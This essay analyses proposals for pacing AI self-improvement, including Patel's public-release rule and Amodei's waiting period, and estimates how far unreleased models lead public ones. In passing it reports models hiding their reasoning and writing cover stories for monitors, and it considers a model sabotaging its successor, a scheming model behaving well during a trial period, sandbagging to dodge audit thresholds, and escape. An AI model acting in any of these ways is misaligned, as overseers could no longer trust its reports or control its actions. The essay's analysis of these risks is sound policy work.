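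## The case for releasing the strongest models to everyone

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, wants everyone to be able to use the strongest models, rather than rely only on inspectors and confidential assessors to examine them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei suggested that companies should have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Patel agreed two days later, but proposed that the public should have the model during the wait.

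### What each rule would forbid

Both proposals concern recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to develop better AI models. Amodei describes it as a spectrum. At the mild end, Anthropic has for years used models to write code that filters data. At the extreme end, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei thinks that models can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let them. He uses the waiting period to draw a line between the two ends.

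Anthropic has also adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026) quotes its wording in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The table compares this wait with the two proposals.

| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's own commitment | Patel's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | Each model that advances the frontier | Any model that a company wants to use to build its successor |
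| Forbidden use | Enhancing the capabilities of future frontier models | Research aimed at improving future models' capabilities | Building the successor |
| How long | 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it substantially | 14 days after training | Until the public has had the model for at least 90 days |
| Must the public have the model? | No | No | Yes |

Amodei's waiting period would let a company train a model in secret, wait 90 days and then use it to build the next one. Patel's rule would forbid using an unreleased model for that purpose, however long the company waited. Neither wait would stop staff from using a new model for other work, though Amodei's law would separately let the government block internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

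Patel would let companies withhold some models and add safeguards before releasing others. The public version could even refuse to help with advanced AI research. For example, Anthropic could use its Mythos model for AI research only if the public already had Fable, its more heavily safeguarded counterpart.

### Too dangerous for customers, too dangerous to build the next model

One objection is that the strongest models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that if a company doubts its safeguards would stop a customer from getting help with a bioweapon, it has even more reason to doubt they would stop a model from sabotaging its successor. The model might, for example, leave holes in the software that contains the successor. This would be worse than misuse by a customer, because the successor could do everything the current model can and more. Patel compares keeping such a model inside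 the company to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby.

Patel concludes that the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor, but release adds the risk of misuse by the public. A model that obeys every instruction could be fairly safe among a small, vetted staff, but it is dangerous in public because some users will ask it for help with a pathogen. Patel's argument is therefore strong when a company withholds a model because it can't control it, and weaker when the company's main worry is the users. Control seems to be a problem at the moment. In Axios, Mills (2026) cites sources who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

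Patel expects public use to expose faults that the company can then fix. If n independent uses produce no serious fault, the true rate of such faults is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. A hundred million uneventful conversations would put the rate below about 3 in 100 million, assuming that someone would have noticed any fault. But this estimate covers only the kinds of conversation people had. Few customers would ask the model to run a frontier lab's training pipeline, and if the public version refused to do AI research, outsiders could not watch it do the work that the wait is supposed to make safer. A scheming model might also behave well for 90 days. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, says Patel's essay substantially changed his mind about releasing powerful models, but he is not convinced that a trouble-free public period would be strong evidence of safety.

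The argument that release would alert governments depends less on what the model does in those 90 days. Officials and voters who have used a model don't have to take the company's word for what it can do. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an informal post from mid-2026, made this case before Patel did. It cites *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, while the public has models that are months out of date and nobody takes effective action. The mechanism is plausible, but a fictional scenario is not evidence that this would happen.

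The same post argues that wide access limits the concentration of power, because one company or a small group would no longer be the only ones with the strongest tools. It also recommends that companies release models that can, or nearly can, automate AI research before using them for that research, because a model with bad goals could pass them on to its successor. This recommendation is close to Patel's rule.

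### Why companies may stop releasing their best models

Patel thinks that without such a rule, the leading companies will eventually stop releasing anything close to their best models. One reason is that delays matter more as progress speeds up. If models improve twice as fast, a three-month delay leaves the public twice as far behind.

He also expects the delays to get longer, because release takes a lot of work that contributes nothing to the next model. A company has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model for things that customers want but its own researchers don't need, such as making slides or animated videos. Patel also thinks AI is a year or two from being able to do some white-collar jobs from start to finish, and that companies may fear a public or government backlash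 if each release threatens more jobs.

A company may care less about income from customers than about reaching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before its rivals. Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, roughly a third of all use of Claude is now Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and more than 70% of Anthropic's compute goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

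These figures show that internal work is growing, but not that Anthropic is losing interest in customers. It went public in November 2026, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) describes investors as pressing AI labs to release new models. Patel's prediction would come true only if a company could fund its research without selling access to its best model, or could persuade investors to wait.

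### Would release slow the race?

In his first essay on pacing, in September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. His waiting period would probably gain much less time than that. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested it in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

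Lifland (2026) published similar estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* on the AI Futures Project's blog. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both sets of figures come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland welcomes the wait but wants a longer one. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks AI companies need to stop altogether.

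Patel's rule would cause a longer delay, because the time a company spends preparing for release would come on top of the 90 days. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. Even if Anthropic had released it on 24 June, Patel's rule would have kept Mythos from working on its successor until 22 September, almost seven months after internal use began. The rule would give companies a strong reason to release sooner, as Patel wants, but also a reason to rush their safeguards. Amodei's rule creates less of this pressure, because a company can wait out the period without releasing anything.

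An earlier proposal might achieve much the same result without requiring release. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to do AI research. It predicted that companies would then probably release models to the public before using them for that research.

Public release could also help rivals. Whitfill describes a competitor that waits for OpenAI to build several generations of models, then uses the latest one to build something better at a fraction of the cost. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this kind of acceleration plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but tentatively concludes that the benefits are greater. Patel would therefore let public models refuse to do frontier AI research. Whitfill asks whether anyone has shown, legally or technically, how a company could stop competitors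 from using its models this way. Companies can at least block rivals they can identify. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access because OpenAI staff were using Anthropic's coding tool.

In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), suggested that the lab with the top model should not use it for frontier research, but that everyone else should be able to. Howard opposes slowing down AI development and offered this as advice to people who favour a slowdown. He thought the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. However, a rival could use the top model to build a better one.

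*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* describes a more developed version of this idea, in which a lab that uses a model internally must also offer it to researchers at other labs. If Anthropic built an excellent coding model, Google DeepMind could combine it with its own scientific data and produce a better science model than Anthropic's. Labs would then have less reason to spend heavily on models that automate AI research, because competitors would share the benefit. The essay acknowledges that progress might speed up at first, as weaker labs caught up, and that labs might offer rivals a worse version or charge absurdly high prices.

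Patel's exception for AI research therefore has a drawback. If labs block such research on their public models, they keep much of the advantage that drives the race. If they don't, rivals may be able to use a new model for research during the 90 days when its maker can't.

### Determined users and dangerous abilities

Safeguards on a public model have to withstand people who keep trying to get around them. *Beware delaying public deployment* rated the risk of catastrophic misuse as quite low for models at about Mythos's level, but said later models would probably bring real trade-offs. It concluded that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and is probably harmful in the longer term, because society would have less practice at handling dangerous models.

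The balance also differs between biology and hacking. A new pathogen is probably harder to defend against than a cyberattack, but a company can make its model refuse dangerous biology requests without depriving many defenders of help. Refusing hacking requests hurts defenders more, because they need to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. This favours strict limits on biology and wider access to cyber abilities. Patel's rule would permit this combination, since he accepts safeguards on the public version.

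Another option is to always give defenders the newest models well before the public gets them. According to the post, this idea deserves serious consideration but would be expensive and require a lot of discipline. If a company later released a much stronger model all at once, the public might be less prepared than if it had seen steady improvement.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Some people familiar with the labs have reached the opposite conclusion to Patel's. Mills reports a debate within Anthropic, OpenAI and the wider research community about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders might still benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. Other insiders want companies to stop training new models entirely.

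If a company keeps a model internal, fewer people can misuse it, and the model would need greater abilities to seize control than if customers everywhere were using it. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts the second point but doubts that a company could keep a dangerous superhuman model inside for long. The model might convince its makers that it was safe, or influence their decision about release. Competition and the model's usefulness would put pressure on the company to release it, and it could escape or be stolen.

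An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model, supports this. The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, but also said that Anthropic might hold models back. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. If a company slowed its releases but not its internal work, outsiders would fall further behind, so *Beware delaying public deployment* advises against delaying releases alone.

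### Defining a new model and enforcing the wait

Companies save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, so a waiting period needs a clear starting point. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that a company send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it wants to use. A hash is a short code computed from the exact weights, so the auditor could later confirm which version the company was using without having a copy of the model. The company could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and eventually up to 90. It could continue training during that time, and an auditor could approve early use in an emergency.

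The rule would apply once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If each checkpoint were compared only with the one before it, a company could avoid the wait by improving its model in small steps. With a 10% threshold, for example, four 3% improvements would never trigger a wait, but together they would put the model about 12.6% ahead of the last one to complete its wait. In practice nobody can measure ability that precisely, and a company might train a model to do badly on the relevant tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this deception by giving the model extra training on AI research tasks and checking the company's own research for signs of it.

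Patel's rule also requires deciding whether the public and internal versions are the same model. Comparing hashes isn't enough, because even a little extra safety training changes the weights and therefore the hash. Someone would have to judge how much the public version could differ and still count as the same model.

Outsiders could easily check when a company released a model, but not whether it had already used that model to build another. The AI Futures Project says that enforcing its nine-month rule would require auditors to see what models were doing inside the company and decide which activities counted as AI research. It thinks auditors could do this with some practice, but that companies could use exceptions for safety research to get around the rule. Filing hashes would not reveal a model the company had never declared. To find one, an auditor would need an employee willing to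 report it or an independent way to see what the company's computers were running.

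## How far unreleased models are ahead of public ones

Outsiders can more easily find out how long a company kept a model to itself than how much better it was than any public model at the time. Companies and reporters publish dates, but outsiders can rarely run the same tests on an internal model and a public one. The table covers seven cases in which a company used a model before releasing it, or without releasing it. "By" means the model was already in use on that date, though its use may have begun much earlier.

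| Model | First known internal use | First public sign | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By July 2025 | July 2025 | No date; OpenAI promised a better version |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | March 2026, by accident | None; Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5, on 9 June |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | By 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | None planned |
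| OpenAI's Astra | By 1 August 2026 | 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | 1 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | Not known |
| OpenAI's model behind 722 mathematics manuscripts | By 6 October 2026 | 6 October 2026 | None by 24 November |
| The Claude behind the Riemann hypothesis proof | By 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | None by 24 November |

OpenAI's September and October entries may be versions of the same model.

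The dates for Mythos Preview are the most complete. Anthropic's staff got an early version on 24 February, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Outsiders first heard of it in March, through an accidental leak by the company. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave selected partners access for defensive security work. It withheld the model from everyone else largely because of the model's hacking ability, although the company's safety policy did not require this.

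Fable 5, which the public got on 9 June, is a different model from Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, with the same weights but different safeguards. The 105 days from 24 February to 9 June are therefore how long the public waited for a model comparable to Mythos Preview. For hacking, the wait continued after 9 June. When Fable 5's filters detect a cybersecurity request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the public version is only about as good as Opus 4.8 on those tasks.

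By the time a company releases a model, it may already have a stronger one. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published five days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had been training a "significantly more capable" model since 28 August. It had begun using that model on 1 September, two days before Astra's release, while training continued.

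Anthropic's Model 2 followed Fable 5 almost as quickly. Staff use it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders know about it from a risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August. That report covers events only up to 15 July, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. If each one stops a month before publication, a model that staff start using just after the cut-off could go unreported for about seven months.

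OpenAI's olympiad model had no clear release date. A team of three began the work a few months before the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, and the model reached a gold-medal score. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reports that Alexander Wei, who led the team, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the public not to expect that level of mathematics for several months. Their colleague Jerry Tworek thought a release was possible by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). He later promised a different product, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. Tworek also said that public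 releases need a lot of polish, so some of the delay was ordinary product work.

### From days to ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, merges the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best public score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the 105-day wait after Mythos Preview is worth

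14 × 105/365 ≈ 4 points.

For comparison, Epoch's newsletter of 11 November, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. On this estimate, Anthropic's staff had a lead slightly smaller than that five-point gap.

Epoch's scores for individual models give a rough check. Fable 5 scored 161.0, and Opus 4.6, the best Claude on sale in February, scored 155.6. If Mythos Preview was about as good as Fable 5, Anthropic's staff began with a lead of about 5.5 points over the company's customers, somewhat more than the trend implies. Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview's gains were above its previous trend. That lead shrank to 4.7 points when the company released Opus 4.7 in April and to 2.7 when it released Opus 4.8 in late May.

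Customers willing to buy from a competitor could have caught up sooner. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April, 58 days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, and scored 161.3 on Epoch's index. These comparisons are rough, because Epoch's uncertainty range for Fable 5 runs from about 158 to 169. The index also averages over many skills, and Mythos Preview stood out most in hacking, where customers may not have caught up at all.

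Days are an imperfect measure of the gap because ability rises unevenly, so the same wait can leave the public a little or a long way behind. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the best public score didn't move for roughly a year. In autumn 2026 it rose five points in the 67 days between Astra and Fable 5.2. At that pace, it would rise about 27 points a year, and a 105-day wait would be worth nearly eight points. Two releases are too few to establish a new trend, however.

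Converting points back into time is no easier. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best models with published weights were on average four months and eight points behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, eight points would take almost seven months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make a similar improvement, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

The size of the gap also depends on which ability is measured. On Anthropic's version of the index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Zvi Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic deliberately did not give Model 2 a wide range of general skills. If so, an average understates its lead in AI research, the ability that matters most to people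 who worry about labs speeding up in secret.

### What the mathematics results show

Mathematics provides the best public evidence of what unreleased models can do, because outsiders can check a proof without any access to the model that found it. Labs increasingly publish proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, so a company can't pass off a false proof the way it could exaggerate a test score.

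The results became much stronger during 2026. In May an internal OpenAI model solved the planar unit distance problem, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes*. In September OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. It proved that the standard equations for fluids can break down, since in them a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

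A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, according to *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (The Straits Times, 2026). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it while working with an unreleased research version of Claude. He published millions of lines of Lean code but no ordinary paper, because the proof fills more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In August, Anthropic had reported that an unreleased Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had trained a better model by November or Alpöge had found a better way to use the old one.

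The same difficulty affects the Navier–Stokes result, although OpenAI described its method in some detail. The winning group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They reached the solution about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and Astra needed another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. OpenAI's staff helped by giving separate groups different versions of the problem, moving agents over from other problems when an easier fluids problem was solved, and passing the most useful findings between groups. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

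Solving Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, which would cost a customer $1.3 million at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. Part of the apparent gap between models may therefore come from a difference in budget. A fair comparison would give Astra the same number of agents, the same help and the same four days, but OpenAI reported no such run. The ten mathematical results that OpenAI credited to Astra in August are easier to compare with what customers can do, because each cost less than $2,000 at the prices of an existing public model.

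### The models nobody hears about

Everything above concerns models that somebody revealed. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions" that it doesn't intend to release. Model 2 was one of them, and outsiders know little or nothing about the rest. The known cases are not a random sample of hidden models, so their average lead over public models may differ a lot from the average for all hidden models.

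The bias probably makes the waits look too short. Suppose a lab has trained three models. It released one after 60 days and another after 100, and has kept the third unreleased for 200 days so far. An outsider who knows only about the first two would calculate an average wait of 80 days. The true average is already at least 120 days and will keep rising until the third model comes out. In the table, only Astra has a general release date of its own, and Mythos Preview has one only if Fable 5 counts as its replacement.

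For ability, the bias may work in the opposite direction, because companies have much more reason to announce an internal model that solves a famous problem than one that is barely better than the public one. Chance also affects what the public learns. OpenAI says it began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It later traced the rumours to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a related problem. Without those rumours, the public might have waited much longer to learn that OpenAI had a model stronger than Astra.

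Companies can also choose which results to show. When OpenAI published Astra's ten results, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The success rate can be estimated for the October manuscripts. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, put the number of problems the model had tried at about 4,000, most of them with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9%. That is remarkable for research problems, but a reader who saw only the 722 manuscripts would not know how often the model had failed.

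It is even better if someone else chooses the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a research-level challenge set by outside mathematicians, and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI could still decide whether to take part and which attempts to publish, but it could not choose problems that suited its model.

### Whether competition keeps the gap small

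People who think the gap is small usually point to competition. A lab that withholds its best model risks losing customers to a rival with a similar one. Epoch's records seem to support this, since no public model after GPT-4 has led the index for long, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A lab that held a model back for half a year could expect to find many equally good ones on the market.

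Unreleased models could be far ahead of public ones even when the public models are close to each other. If every lab kept each model for six months before release, the lead among public models would change hands just as often, but the public would see each change six months late. Competition can also widen the gap. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" rivals. Under that pressure, a lab benefits from having a better model whether or not it sells it.

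Others think the gap is wide and growing. In AI Frontiers in August 2025, Acharya and Delaney treated the olympiad model as typical and described internal systems as "considerably ahead" of public ones. A discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also cited Altman's warning as evidence that GPT-5 might be well behind OpenAI's internal models. The argument for a growing gap is that AI now speeds up AI research. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If internal models do more of a lab's research, the lab should improve faster, and the same delay before release would leave the public further behind.

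Statements from the companies support both views, partly because they concern different models. OpenAI called its September model significantly more capable than one it had released days earlier. Anthropic described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to sound impressive. Anthropic also had a reason to sound modest, because its statement appeared in a report arguing that the risk from its models was low.

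More than two dozen anonymous sources spoke to Mills in November, and they describe the unreleased models as "far more powerful" than the public ones. With that many sources, it is unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the story, and neither company's spokesperson disputed it in the replies Mills quotes. This is good evidence that stronger models exist and that people close to the labs disagree about whether to release them.

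The article is much weaker evidence about the size of the gap. Two dozen colleagues who have all seen the same demonstration may add little to what one of them could report. Mills describes the sources as familiar with the internal debates, but they may not all have used the models. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. "Far more powerful" is also unclear without a date and a model to compare against. The article appeared two weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, so a source comparing an internal model with what was on sale in October would have described a larger gap than the one that remained.

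The gap that these sources describe as widening is between what models can do and how well people can control them. Their testimony does not show that the public is falling further behind. The known waits have, if anything, become shorter. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model, whereas the public waited 105 days for a counterpart to Mythos Preview. To show that the gap in ability is growing, someone would have to score a lab's best internal and best public models on the same tests at regular intervals. Anthropic's figures for Model 2 and Mythos 5 provide such a comparison for only one point in time.

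## Why published tests and reports leave capabilities uncertain

Regular scores for internal and public models would help outsiders a lot but would still leave doubt about what the models can do. Companies omit much of what a reader needs to interpret a score. Even a complete report describes only what a model did under particular conditions, and the model may be able to do much more under better ones.

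### What companies leave out

Researchers at Stanford and three other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much hardware it used to train its flagship model. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

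Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the whole industry is opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and how the models affect society. Companies publish more about their tests, but often too little for others to repeat them. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well from memory, so without this information a reader can't tell how much of a score reflects ability.

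The fall from 58 to 40 is hard to interpret. The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers raised the bar for several of them, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. They also added four companies that scored badly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney (14 each). Those four scores add up to 86, and the unrounded average for all 13 companies was 40.69. The nine companies that had also been in the 2024 edition therefore averaged

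(13 × 40.69 − 86) / 9 ≈ 49.

So the newcomers account for roughly half of the apparent fall, although several other companies had left the Index since 2024, which also affects the comparison.

Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. The 2025 edition still appears to be the latest, since the 2026 journal article by Wan and colleagues reports the same study.

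Companies sometimes say that they are withholding information. Anthropic redacts its public risk reports where it thinks the text would help people misuse a model or reveal commercial secrets, and shows the full text to employees and some outside reviewers. Mythos Preview had improved faster than Anthropic's earlier trend, and the company wanted to know whether AI was already speeding up its research. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that humans had made the key advances without much help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", and withheld the details because they would reveal sensitive research.

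### Did Anthropic report on Mythos late?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing updates to its risk assessments. The version in force in March 2026 required an update when Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those it had already assessed. It also required one within 30 days if Anthropic decided that an internal model could pose "significant risks" beyond those of its public models.

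Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the company published its update 42 days later, on 7 April. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* gives two arguments that this was too late.

The first concerns outside access. Anthropic's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. In April, Anthropic also announced access for more than 40 other organisations. The post argues that if that counted as public deployment, so did the partners' earlier access. One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use a model, and they couldn't use this one. Another pointed out that Anthropic's system card cites the public deployment rule when explaining why the company published the update.

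The second argument, about the 30-day period, is weaker, and the post itself treats it as unclear. The period begins only when Anthropic decides that a model poses significant additional risks, and the policy sets no deadline for deciding. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Whether that increase is significant depends on how one reads the word. The comments on the post include no reply from Anthropic.

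If the 30 days began on the first day of internal use, the update was only about 12 days late. But a company that decides when its own deadline starts could delay much longer. An outsider who sees no update can't tell whether the company has no such model, has judged its model safe enough, or hasn't yet decided.

### What "four times as productive" means

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its technical staff about four times as productive, based on a survey in which they compared working with the model to working with no AI. Their answers varied widely, and the geometric mean was "on the order of 4×". (The geometric mean of three answers is the cube root of their product, so answers of 2, 4 and 8 give 4.) Anthropic published very little else about the survey.

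Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that a fourfold productivity gain could mean very different things. One reading is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, but some of that work may have been low-value tasks that people took on only because AI made them easy. A much stronger reading is that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its staff could do everything four times as fast without it, including thinking and holding meetings. Redwood calls this speed-up serial labour acceleration and estimates it, with low confidence, at about 1.55x for Anthropic.

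The difference matters because Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a danger threshold. In Redwood's rough model, research speeds up by a factor of

s^0.55 × c^0.45,

where s is serial labour acceleration and c is the growth in compute for experiments. If staff work four times as fast with the same compute, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to bigger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, close to the threshold. With Redwood's own estimate of 1.55, progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

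Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require productivity gains roughly ten times larger than those it observed. In Redwood's model, an acceleration of about 5.3 times would be enough. Either Anthropic uses a very different model of AI progress, or its survey measured something much looser than serial labour acceleration. If Anthropic does use a different model, Redwood thinks it should publish it or show it to outside reviewers.

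Anthropic also asked 18 people about the model's strengths and limits. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with its previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

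Redwood wanted a third party to run such surveys. In early November, shortly before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, METR published an outside assessment of how AI affects the pace of the company's research (Slashdot, *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models*, 2026). The argument has continued since then, and in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz began the heading of his section on Anthropic's assessment of automated research with "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

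### Why a score is usually a minimum

Even if a company published everything, an honest test would show only that its model can do at least that well. Testers try to get a model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. For its biology tests, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview tools, let it reason at length, and improved the prompts after studying its failures. It also tested a "helpful-only" version, because refusing a question lowers a model's score even if it may be able to answer. It reported the best score from any version.

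The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up a demanding piece of code. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard software and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental setup. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to forty, so the same model fell short of the eight-hour mark in one setup and passed the forty-hour mark in the other. Its result with the experimental setup also exceeded that of the newer Mythos Preview, which achieved a 399-fold speed-up with the standard software.

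Test results also depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, rates hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert and finds the longest ones that models can complete reliably. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and a user who allowed more might get a model to complete longer tasks.

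Someone with a larger budget can also make more attempts. In April the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 83% for five attempts and 97% for ten. A model with a mediocre score can therefore be almost certain to succeed at least once for someone who keeps trying.

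A score also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, three more than the earlier version. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. If the versions were equally good and succeeded nine times between them, the later one would get six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. But the later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that every earlier model had failed to complete, so it probably had improved.

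Testers can also lower a score by accident. Anthropic found that a bug had limited its models to 200,000 tokens of text in its research tests, even when they could handle a million, so it had to test Opus 4.6 again. Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered other oversights that it acknowledged could have led it to underestimate its models' capabilities.

### Tests that are too easy

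Researchers call a test saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which compares developers' disclosures about 28 models, lists a score of 99.9 for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games. Even a much better model could hardly score higher.

Item response theory, the statistical method behind Epoch's index and Anthropic's version of it, shows why. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty b with probability

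P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

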